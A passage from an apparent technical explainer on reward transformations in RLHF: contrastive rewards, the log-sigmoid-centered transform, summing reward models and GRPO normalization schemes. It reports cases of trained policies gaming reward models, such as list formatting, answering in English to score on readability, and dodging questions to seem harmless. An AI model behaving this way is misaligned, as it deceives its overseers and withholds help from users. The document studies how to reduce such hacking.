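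It also isn't clear from the paper whether the ordinary PPO runs kept the division by the running standard deviation. If they did, the contrastive version differed from them in three ways, two of which change the effective KL coefficient. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further toward high scores, which could raise the win rate even if the reference responses had no effect. Shen's group don't compare the methods at equal KL divergence.

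### Critics and noisy gradients

A shift can still help before training reaches the optimum, because PPO's critic no longer has to learn most of each prompt's offset. Without the shift, all responses to a low-scoring prompt can look like failures at first. This fits another of Shen's findings, that contrastive rewards helped more on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly.

In these runs, though, the critic started from the reward model's parameters, so on a complete response it would initially predict roughly the raw score. That prediction is right for raw rewards, but for contrastive rewards it is off by the reference score, which was 4.5 points in the recipe example. On partial responses, the reward model's outputs aren't meaningful as rewards, so the critic has to learn with either kind of reward. Subtracting the reference score could therefore help or hurt at first. If the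 gains come from the critic, they should shrink with longer training or more critic updates.

Less noisy gradients are another possible explanation, and we can check how the noise would depend on the number of reference responses, k. Suppose the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the code subtracts no other baseline except the overall mean. The reference score is an average of k random scores, so subtracting it adds a variance of 1/k. The standard deviation of the rewards across prompts is then as follows.

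| Standard deviation of the prompts' average scores | No reference | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

One reference response removes most of the excess noise when offsets vary a lot between prompts, and four more help only slightly. If the offsets vary little, one reference response adds more noise than it removes, and using five is barely better than using none.

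Shen's group found that on helpfulness, the lead over PPO grew from 3 points with one reference response to 15 with three and 18.5 with five, which doesn't match either row of the table. On harmlessness, the leads were 16, 12 and 18 points, with no clear trend. For summarization, the paper lists leads of 3, 15 and 28 points. But if its columns are in the same order as for the other tasks, the win and loss rates show the contrastive version losing by 3 points with one reference response and by 15 with three. Each task had so few prompts that the whole pattern could be noise.

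PPO's critic already serves as a baseline, so variance should fall less than in the table once the critic is accurate. In GRPO and RLOO, variance does not fall at all, because the stored reference score cancels out.

### When normalization follows the subtraction

Centering can also change the effective strength of the KL penalty when the code whitens the scores afterward. Suppose average scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. If the code whitens the raw scores over each batch and then subtracts the KL penalty, it divides the scores by about 3.16, so β = 0.05 acts like 0.16. If it subtracts a reference score based on five responses before whitening, it divides by about 1.10, so β acts like 0.055.

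The KL penalty is now almost three times weaker relative to the raw scores, although the team has only subtracted a constant from each prompt and left β unchanged. Rewards would probably rise faster, and the team could easily credit the reference responses rather than the weaker penalty. Whitening the advantages instead doesn't have this effect.

Isolating the effect of the reference score would require training with and without it, keeping the multiplier on the scores fixed, and comparing the policies at equal KL divergence over several random seeds. In PPO, any remaining benefit would have to come from the critic or from less noisy updates, and it should fade as training approaches the optimum.

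## The log-sigmoid transform against a reference response

Subtracting a reference score doesn't change the optimal policy, but it gives each prompt's scores a zero point with a definite meaning, and a nonlinear function can then bend the scale at that point. In their 2024 paper on transforming rewards, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace the raw score with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference score for prompt x. They call this the log-sigmoid-centered transform, or LSC. Training maximizes the average of u minus the usual KL penalty, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

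### Sampling only good responses

Wang's group derive the formula from a goal for training. They call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The ideal model would write whatever the reference policy writes, on condition that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y).

To control how strongly training favors good responses, they raise the second factor to the power 1/β:

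π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

By the tilting formula, the optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). The two expressions agree if exp(u) equals P(good | x, y), so the reward should be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), and its logarithm is LSC.

At β = 1, rejection sampling would produce the same policy. You would draw a response from the reference policy and keep it only if a labeler preferred it to the reference response. At β = 1/2, two labelers judging independently would both have to prefer it, and at β = 0.05, twenty would. A response with an even chance of beating the reference response would pass the twenty-labeler test about once in a million tries. A typical KL coefficient therefore sets a much stricter standard than the definition of a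 good response.

### Why the log-sigmoid needs a reference

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, log σ(r) depends partly on the arbitrary prompt offset. If people had instead labeled single responses as good or bad, the reward model would learn the log-odds that a response is good, and log σ(r) would be the right reward without a reference score.

The earlier recipes score 5 and 4, so their log σ(r) values are −0.007 and −0.018. The legal answers score −3 and −4, which gives −3.05 and −4.02. The transform shrinks the 1-point gap between the recipes to 0.01 but the gap between the legal answers only to 0.97, so the difference between the recipes would have almost no effect on training. A second reward model with different offsets could predict the same preference for every pair but make the difference between the legal answers the one with almost no effect.

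If the lower-scored response in each pair serves as the reference, the offset cancels and both gaps become 0.38.

### The shape of the curve

Far below the reference score, u is almost equal to r − r_ref. Far above it, u approaches zero from below. The slope is σ(r_ref − r), which is also the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the reference response. Compared with training on raw scores, the effect of a small change in score is multiplied by this slope, so the local effective KL coefficient is β divided by the slope.

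| Score minus reference score | Chance of beating the reference | u | Slope | Local effective KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | 0.98 | 1.02β |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.88 | 1.1β |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 | 2β |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.12 | 8.4β |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.02 | 56β |

Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference response with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the reference policy's ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. If the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between these two responses, and the researchers doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart.

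The exponent makes the contrast larger at realistic settings. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 10²⁰ for raw scores and 1.2 for transformed scores.

LSC preserves most of the reward gained by improving a response that scores below the reference. Under LSC at β = 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 10% to 50% multiplies its relative probability by 5, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies that probability by 1.8. With raw scores, each step multiplies it by 9.

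The objective also averages over prompts, and LSC shifts the emphasis toward prompts where responses score below the reference. Raising a response from 4 points below the reference score to 2 points below adds 1.89 to the transformed reward, but raising one from 4 points above to 6 points above adds only 0.02. With raw scores, both changes add 2. At the exact optimum, prompts don't compete with each other because each has its own distribution, but in practice they do, because a real network has limited training time and shares its parameters across prompts.

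### Hacks under the transform

In the running example, the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The raw scores are 0, 2 and 6, and C is a hack. If B is the reference response, the reference score is 2 and the values of u for A, B and C are −2.13, −0.69 and −0.02.

| Reward | Reference score | β | A | B | C (hack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
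| LSC | 2 | 1 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| LSC | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 17% | 83% |
| LSC | 0 | 1 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| LSC | 0 | 0.25 | 12% | 57% | 31% |
| LSC | 6 | 1 | 3% | 9% | 88% |

At β = 1 and a reference score of 2, B becomes the most common response, which doesn't happen with the raw scores at any β. However, the hack's share falls partly because the effective penalty is stronger. This optimum has a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the reference policy. Raw scores reach the same divergence at β ≈ 2.9, where the shares are 31%, 30% and 39%. At this divergence, LSC lowers the hack's share from 39% to 31% and raises B's from 30% to 47%.

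Lowering β to 0.25 restores most of the hack's share. The remaining gap between B and C is only 0.67, but dividing it by 0.25 gives 2.7 nats. At the same distance from the reference policy, raw scores would give the hack 87%, so LSC's 83% is hardly an improvement. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy writes only C under either reward, because an increasing function never changes which response scores highest.

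The protection is much stronger against rare hacks. Since u is never positive, exp(u/β) is never above 1, and only the normalization can raise a response's probability. The probability can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/Z, where Z is the average of P(good)^(1/β) over the reference policy's samples. Suppose the samples' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference score is their 85th percentile. No response can then become more than 3.4 times as likely at β = 1, or 2,200 times at β = 0.05, whereas raw scores set no such limit.

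A hack that the reference policy writes once in a million samples would thus stay below 1% of the optimal policy's output at β = 0.05. At β = 0.005 the limit rises to about 24 million times, so even a hack that rare could dominate its output. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, ran LSC at β = 0.005 and found it weaker than Wang's group had. The low coefficient may partly explain the difference.

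### Choosing the reference score

The reference score sets where the curve bends, so engineers have to choose it. If it is too high, almost all responses fall on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the optimum resembles the one for raw scores. In the example, the hack still gets 88% with a reference score of 6.

If the reference score is too low, the transform gives every response nearly the same reward and training stops early. With a reference score of −8, all three responses are on the flat part of the curve, and the optimal policy at β = 1 is practically the same as the reference policy. A lower β can compensate for a moderately low reference score. For example, a reference score of 0 with β = 0.25 leaves the hack at 31%, the same as a reference score of 2 with β = 1, and gives B a larger share.

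*SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, describes a case of early saturation. Its reward models classify videos and output unbounded scores. The experiments compared using these scores as rewards with using their sigmoid, without a reference score. The sigmoid pushed large positive and negative scores close to 1 and 0, so videos in the same group received almost equal rewards, their advantages nearly vanished, and training stalled. The experiments didn't test LSC, which has no flat part at the low end, but a reference score far below the policy's level would have a similar effect.

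Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good response, that the model can achieve, and that falls in the range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that", so a response counts as harmless if the reward model prefers it to a refusal.

A refusal would score far too low to serve as the reference for helpfulness, so they use the 85th percentile of the scores for responses sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model. They sample 64 responses to each prompt, then train one model to predict the mean score from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. Assuming the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is the predicted mean plus 1.04 predicted standard deviations. Predicting the percentile, rather than reading it directly off the samples, also works for prompts with no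 sampled responses.

Skewed scores break that assumption. If 90% of responses to a prompt score 0.33 and 10% score −3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the method sets the reference score at 1.04, which is higher than any of the responses. If 90% score −0.33 and 10% score 3, the reference score is again 1.04, although the true 85th percentile is −0.33. This may not matter much if the goal is only a reasonable bar, but it means that the share of responses that count as "good" varies between prompts.

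The training algorithm can also undo the flattening. Suppose four responses in a GRPO group score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference score. Their values of u differ by less than 0.05, so the policy should have almost nothing left to gain on this prompt. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.018, which produces advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.92. The transform still changes the spacing between responses, but it no longer reduces the overall size of the advantages that push the policy toward higher scores.

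### Experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used two public datasets of conversations with a digital assistant. Each example has two possible final replies and a label showing which one a person found more helpful (44,000 examples) or more harmless (42,000). They used half of each dataset to train a reward model based on T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, and the other half for the alignment step. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model that they first fine-tuned on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data.

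They ran PPO at a range of KL coefficients for 20,000 steps, which they found to be enough for convergence, and plotted win rates against KL divergence.

The researchers evaluated the results with two models. The first was T5-XXL, a much larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. A reply won on helpfulness if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's replies, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The second was a medium-sized PaLM-2 model, which the researchers prompted to choose between a reply from the trained policy and one from the fine-tuned model. They showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight choices per order and took the majority.

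LSC had the higher win rate at every level of KL divergence, on both tasks and with both evaluators. A plain rescaling shouldn't achieve that, since it only acts like a change of β.

The group also compared the reward-model scores of policies with about the same KL divergence. The LSC policy's replies had fewer very high scores, as expected from a reward that flattens out, and also fewer very low ones. Having fewer very low scores suggests that the policy used its limited movement to improve replies that had been poor.

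On helpfulness, the raw-score policies also tended to format replies as lists, a shortcut that Eisenstein's group had already described. On harmlessness, they often told users to consult a professional, which Wang's group measured by searching for words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". Both patterns were much less common in the LSC policies.

The evidence from lists is somewhat stronger than the evidence from professions, because the group found the profession pattern by running a topic model on replies from a raw-score policy at a KL divergence of about 14 nats. Shortcuts identified in one policy's replies are likely to appear less often in another policy's, and the other policy could have different shortcuts.

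In an ablation on the helpfulness task, neither part of the transform helped by itself. Centering alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid alone, which amounts to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw scores.

### Retuning the KL coefficient

The paper's appendix lists the settings as α = β/(1 + β), so β = α/(1 − α). For example, α = 0.081 means β = 0.088.

| Task | β with raw scores | β with LSC |
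|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.09 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Harmlessness | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

For helpfulness, β = 0.1 is near the weak end of the range for raw scores but near the strong end for LSC, so a team that adds LSC has to retune β.

The factor that converts a β for raw scores into one for LSC varies with the strength of the KL penalty. Each helpfulness list has eight β values, chosen to cover a range of KL divergences. If the values correspond in order, raw scores need a β twice as high as LSC at the strongest penalty and 4.3 times as high at the weakest. The slope of the log-sigmoid curve would explain this pattern. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a slope of 1/2, which is the slope at the reference score. A ratio of 4.3 corresponds to a slope of 0.23, which occurs about 1.2 points above the reference score, where one would expect a policy that has moved further to score.

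### Does the reward model's scale deserve this trust?

LSC treats the gap between two responses' scores as the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, but the gaps reward models learn do not reliably match how often people do.

If a reward model is very overconfident, the gaps between its scores are much too large, and the curve bends more sharply relative to real differences in quality. In the extreme, LSC rises in a straight line up to the reference score and is flat above it. The transform might still help in this case, although u would no longer be the log-probability that a response is good. If the gaps are much too small, all responses fall near the middle of the curve, which is almost straight and has a slope of about 1/2, so LSC does little more than double the effective KL coefficient.

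Fu and colleagues measured the reward model's calibration during training. The reward model predicted the chance that a policy's response would beat one from the fine-tuned model, and they compared this with how often DeepSeek-V3, a large language model acting as judge, preferred the policy's response. The judge preferred the policy's response more often as the predicted chance rose, but the relationship weakened above about 0.8.

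That threshold is about 1.4 points above an ordinary response. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the 85th percentile is 1.04 points above the average, so a response at the threshold is only about 0.35 points past the bend in LSC. The slope there is still 0.41, but setting the reference score at the median would reduce it to 0.2. These numbers combine two experiments and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the 85th percentile may be too high for some reward models.

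LSC also has no lower bound. A response that scores 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20, the same as with centered raw scores. This follows from the derivation, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is very negative, and the optimal policy should almost never produce such a response. During training, though, an occasional −20 among rewards that are mostly between −3 and 0 is hard for PPO's critic to fit. And if the reward model gives a good response such a low score by mistake, the policy will learn to avoid it.

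The evaluations also have weaknesses. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward model, so it may share some of its errors and overrate a policy that exploits them. For helpfulness, its threshold for a win is the 85th percentile, which LSC also used in training. That could favor LSC, which tries to get as many replies as possible over the threshold, while the raw score rewards a reply for exceeding it by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles, and the prompted PaLM-2 model used neither the percentile nor the preference data, so this bias can't explain all of the findings. But both evaluators are language models, and no human judged the results.

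It's also unclear how much of this applies to current systems, because the reward models had 220 million parameters and the policy was the smallest in its family. A better reward model might stay reliable well above the 85th percentile, in which case the flattening would discard useful information.

### Later alternatives

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar shape from economics, where each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction. Below a threshold τ, the reward is linear with an adjustable slope. Above it, in the version the paper uses, the reward is log(r − τ + 1), which flattens more gently than LSC and has no upper limit. A response 4 points above the threshold gets 1.6, while LSC gives at most 0.69 however far a response scores above the reference.

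A test on Gemma 2B applied the transform to a harmlessness score and added an untransformed helpfulness score. The threshold was 0 for every prompt, and the slope below it was 2. A larger Gemma model compared the results with those of a policy trained on the two raw scores, counting each tie as half a win.

| Transform | Preference rate on harmlessness | Preference rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
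| Slope 2 below the threshold, logarithm above | 61% | 52% |
| Slope 1 below, logarithm above | 57% | 27% |
| Slope 2 below, straight line above | 57% | 59% |

The transform with slope 1 and a logarithm above is closest in shape to LSC, and it did badly on helpfulness because the policy dodged questions. This is odd, since a milder penalty for harmful responses should give the policy less reason to dodge. The flattening itself raised harmlessness by 4 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. These results are weak evidence about LSC because the runs used a fixed KL coefficient of 0.2. Doubling the slope therefore also halved the effective coefficient for low harmlessness scores, and the comparison wasn't at equal KL divergence.

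Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a fixed threshold more principled and scalable than a separate reference for each prompt. The prompt offset gives good reason to doubt this, and LSC performed worse with a fixed reference of 0 in the helpfulness ablation. However, the grid search by Maura-Rivero and colleagues selected 0, perhaps because the offsets of their harmlessness model varied little between prompts.

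Another approach keeps the reference policy's samples but uses only the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces a response's score with the fraction of the reference policy's samples that it outscores. Any increasing transform of the raw scores leaves this fraction unchanged, so offsets, gains and overconfidence have no effect on it.

The logarithm of the fraction is closely related to LSC. Both are log-probabilities of winning a comparison, but LSC predicts a human's choice against a fixed reference score, while the log-fraction uses the reward model's own ranking against a random sample. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. By their formula for its distribution, training on the log-fraction with β = 1/(N − 1) has exactly the same distribution as its optimum if no two responses tie. At β = 0.05, N is 21, and no response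 can become more than 21 times as likely. The corresponding limit for LSC was 2,200 in the earlier bell-curve example.

Ranking a response against sampled responses requires more sampling and discards information about the size of score differences. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses for each training prompt. A response that narrowly beats all 100 gets the same reward as one that beats them all by 10 points. Where scores cluster tightly, a trivial difference in score can become a large difference in rank.

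In the experiments, using the fraction itself as the reward gave a better tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence than several established methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same tradeoff on summarization. The experiments didn't include LSC, so they don't show whether ranks work better than log-odds.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same kind of fraction, but to train a policy by ordinary regression on stored responses, without PPO. This works because the fractions for the reference policy's own samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant Z has a known value, β(e^(1/β) − 1), for every prompt. They calculate that if raw scores followed a standard normal distribution, estimating Z at β = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because extremely rare high scores dominate the average.

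## Adding up several reward models

Developers often want a model to be good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless, and train a separate reward model for each property. The usual total is a weighted sum,

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y).

Prompt offsets still have no effect on the optimum, because the sum of two offsets is another offset. Scale matters much more than it does with a single reward model, where a change in β can undo any rescaling. In a weighted sum, halving r₂ has the same effect as halving w₂. Either one changes the trade-off between the two properties, and adjusting β can't restore it.

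Suppose the helpfulness scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 4, the two are uncorrelated, and both weights are 1. The variance of the sum is 1 + 16 = 17, and harmlessness accounts for 94% of it. A response that is 2 standard deviations better than average on helpfulness and 1 standard deviation worse on harmlessness scores 2 points below average in the raw sum. Whitening each model's scores first puts the same response 1 point above average.

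If both sets of scores are normally distributed, we can work out the optimal policy exactly. Each model's average score rises by the variance of its scores divided by β, and the KL divergence is the variance of the total score divided by 2β².

| | Raw sum, β = 1 | Whitened sum, β = 1 | Whitened sum, β = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| KL from the reference policy | 8.5 nats | 1 nat | 8.5 nats |
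| Gain in helpfulness, in standard deviations | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Gain in harmlessness, in standard deviations | 4 | 1 | 2.9 |

As with a single reward, whitening strengthens the KL penalty if β is unchanged. With β lowered to 0.34, the policy moves as far as it did before whitening, but divides that movement evenly among the rewards.

A team doesn't always want an even split. Two well-calibrated reward models share a unit, the log-odds of a labeler's choice, so the wider spread of the harmlessness scores would mean that people agree more about harm than about helpfulness. Whitening removes that information. But the spread may be wider only because the harmlessness model trained for longer, in which case adding the raw scores gives harmlessness more weight than the team intended.

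### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* rewards each response with either its safety score or its helpfulness score, rather than their sum. It uses the safety score if Meta's team had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it uses the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that this threshold flagged were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses.

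Because only one score counts at a time, a very helpful answer can't make up for a low safety score. But the switch can still rank an unsafe response above a safe one. Suppose the prompt is untagged and one response has a safety score of 0.14, which the logit turns into a reward of −1.8. A perfectly safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9, so training favors the unsafe one.

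A fixed threshold also assumes that a score of 0.15 means the same thing on every prompt, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. But Meta's team checked its reward models against three annotators' ratings on a 7-point scale and found them well calibrated overall, which gives the threshold some support.

Whitening comes after the switch between safety and helpfulness scores and uses one standard deviation for the mixture. If safety scores have a spread of 1 and helpfulness scores a spread of 4, the KL penalty is four times as large relative to the spread where the safety score applies as where the helpfulness score does. This mismatch affects how far the policy moves on each kind of prompt.

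### Adding log-sigmoids

Wang and colleagues extend their log-sigmoid transform, which turns a score into the log-probability that a response is good, to several properties. The reward is

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − reference scoreᵢ(x)).

If judgments on the different properties are independent given the prompt and the response, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so u is the log-probability that the response is good on every property. The group calls this a logical AND.

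Their example compares a balanced response with a lopsided one.

| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on property A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of beating the reference on property B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the raw score gaps | 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 | −0.2 + 4.6 = 4.4 |
| Chance of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The two responses have the same raw sum. With the transformed sum at β = 1, training favors the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. At β = 0.05, the factor is that ratio to the 20th power, about 156,000. For the lopsided response, a small improvement on A raises the transformed sum 55 times as much as the same improvement on B.

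The log-sigmoid transform doesn't equalize the spreads, though. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, moving from one standard deviation below the reference score to one above it adds 1 point for the helpfulness scores in the first example and 4 points for the harmlessness scores, the same 1:4 ratio as in the raw sum. But the transform does prevent harmlessness scores far above the reference from compensating for poor helpfulness.

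Wang's group think weights on the terms have no clear meaning, and they set priorities with the reference scores instead. Lowering the reference score for one property makes its term flatten out sooner, so training concentrates on the other property.

### When judgments aren't independent

The assumption concerns judgments of a single response. It can hold even if helpful responses are more harmful on average, but it fails if people's disagreements about a response's helpfulness are correlated with their disagreements about its harmfulness.

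Half of the labelers might consider an answer that gives exact medication doses both helpful and harmless, while the other half consider it neither. Each property then has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.25 that the answer has both, but the true probability is 0.5. If instead the labelers who find the answer helpful are exactly those who find it harmful, the true probability is 0. A vaguer answer with independent probabilities of 0.6 for each property has a 0.36 probability of having both. The transformed sum ranks the vaguer answer above the dosage answer in both cases, which is wrong in the first and right in the second.

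Assuming independence introduces little error when the probabilities are high. However the two qualities depend on each other, the chance of being good on both is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one. The ratio between these chances is 1.8 under independence and could be anywhere from 1.78 to 2.05 without it, so the example largely holds either way.

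Near-duplicate reward models are a more practical problem. If two models measure the same property and labelers always give the same judgment on both, the chance that a response is good on both is p, but adding the scores counts it as p². This has the same effect as halving β for this property alone.

### Helpful and harmless at once

Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum with the two reward models and the policy from their single-reward experiments, using only prompts from the helpfulness data. The baseline was w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness, using the best of nine values of w. A response counted as a win if T5-XXL, the larger evaluator model, scored it above the fine-tuned model's median on both properties.

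The first experiment used best-of-k sampling, with k up to 191. An increasing transform of a single score doesn't change which response best-of-k picks, but a sum of transformed scores can rank responses differently from a sum of raw scores. Best-of-k therefore tests the way of combining scores without the complications of reinforcement learning. The transformed sum won more often for the same k.

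Policies trained on the transformed sum also had higher win rates than raw-sum policies at the same KL divergence. The group argue that a policy close to its starting point has little chance to hack the reward, so the gain at low KL comes mainly from the AND effect. At high KL, the raw-sum policies got worse and the gap grew much wider. The group attribute this to reduced hacking in addition to the AND effect.

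The score distributions fit this interpretation. At matched k or KL, responses from the transformed sum had similar scores on both properties, while those from the raw sum often scored high on one and low on the other. In reinforcement learning, the raw-sum policy optimized for very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight (0.4 against 0.6). It then exploited the helpfulness model more heavily to keep the helpfulness score up. A wider spread of harmlessness scores would explain the emphasis on harmlessness, but the paper doesn't report the spreads.

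The test favors the transformed sum. A win requires scoring above the median on both properties, and in best-of-k the reference scores were those same medians, so the method directly targeted the criteria for a win. In reinforcement learning, the helpfulness reference was the 75th percentile instead. A team willing to accept somewhat more harm for much more help would want a different measure.

The β coefficients also changed a lot. The raw sum with w = 0.6 used β from 0.07 to 0.19, and the transformed sum used β from 0.014 to 0.11. The raw weights add up to 1, whereas the transformed scores are added without weights. Doubling the raw weights to match would double the raw β values to between 0.15 and 0.39, making the smallest raw β about ten times the smallest transformed β.

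### Normalizing each reward within a group

GRPO users usually add the rewards and then standardize the total within each group of responses. This fixes the scale of the total, but the reward with the larger spread still has more influence on the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 4, the correlations are 0.24 and 0.97. The paper's method standardizes each reward within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

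They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with those of the starting model. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
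| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 43% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

The GRPO model learned to answer in English, because text without any Japanese contains no difficult Japanese words. When the target was Chinese, 69% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a direct penalty for the wrong language reduced these rates to about 1% and narrowed the gap in win rates, which became 71.5% and 74%. Normalization seems to have helped mostly by limiting the influence of a badly flawed reward.

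Standardizing within groups wasn't essential, since fixed means and standard deviations from an older dataset also prevented the hacking and did almost as well. Ichihara's group warn, however, that such statistics differ between text domains. They also count it as a success that MO-GRPO left both scores nearly where they started when it combined a reward model with an opposing length reward, though this could equally mean that the policy learned very little.

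*Two is better than one* (2026) gives another example of one reward dominating another, in training without correct answers. When the training code added a voting reward between 0 and 1 to a measure of the model's own certainty and then normalized the sum, the certainty reward's gradient was about ten times as large as the voting reward's, and accuracy fell.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give a different reason for normalizing rewards before adding them. With two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO standardizes each reward separately, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then whitens the sum over the whole batch to keep the scale from growing with the number of rewards.

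They also claim, incorrectly for equal weights, that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The standardized values are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 for the second, so each response's advantage is zero.

GDPO's measured gains are moderate. In tool calling, averaged over five runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76% to 81%. On competition math problems with a 4,000-token length limit, another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly preserved accuracy while making answers shorter.

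### Rare failures get extra weight

Standardizing each reward separately also weights the rewards implicitly. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO effectively divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. Suppose being wrong and being too long each lower the raw reward by 1 point, and of 16 answers, eight are wrong and one is too long. The standard deviations are 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so before batch whitening, being too long lowers an answer's advantage by 4 points, while being wrong lowers it by only 1.9.

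This may be why GDPO enforced the length limit so strictly. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised accuracy on the same competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Like Llama 2's switch, this rule uses one property to decide whether the other counts toward the reward.

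GDPO can also add noise because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is small for any reward that hardly varies, even a minor one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on this noise for GRPO, and the bound grows as the reward variance shrinks.

Other teams' results with GDPO are mixed. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models with seven rewards, and average accuracy with GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the fourth. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four attempts at normalizing each reward separately, none of which beat a baseline with gated rewards. It attributes this to a diluted correctness signal and recommends counting secondary rewards only after correctness. This evidence is weak because two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory.

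Normalization also doesn't stop correlated rewards from counting the same thing twice. Olaleye's group removes the correlations before adding the rewards. With three or four rewards, this gave higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs but slightly lower accuracy on held-out tasks. When two rewards had a correlation of 0.98, the method changed their effective weights from 1 and 0.3 to 2.9 and −2.0. The negative weight fell on the formatting reward, so the policy learned to avoid it, and its average dropped from 0.67 to 0.13.

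### Retuning β for a sum

Each scheme gives the total a different spread, so a β tuned for one scheme won't suit another. The table uses the earlier example of two uncorrelated, equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The last column gives the β for each scheme that is the same fraction of the total's standard deviation, assuming the code adds the KL penalty after the normalization.

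| Scheme | Weight of a harmlessness point relative to a helpfulness point | Standard deviation of the total | β comparable to 0.05 on the raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1 | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| Whiten each reward, then add | 1/4 | 1.4 | 0.017 |
| Add, then standardize (GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Standardize each, then add (MO-GRPO) | 1/4 | 1.4 | 0.017 |
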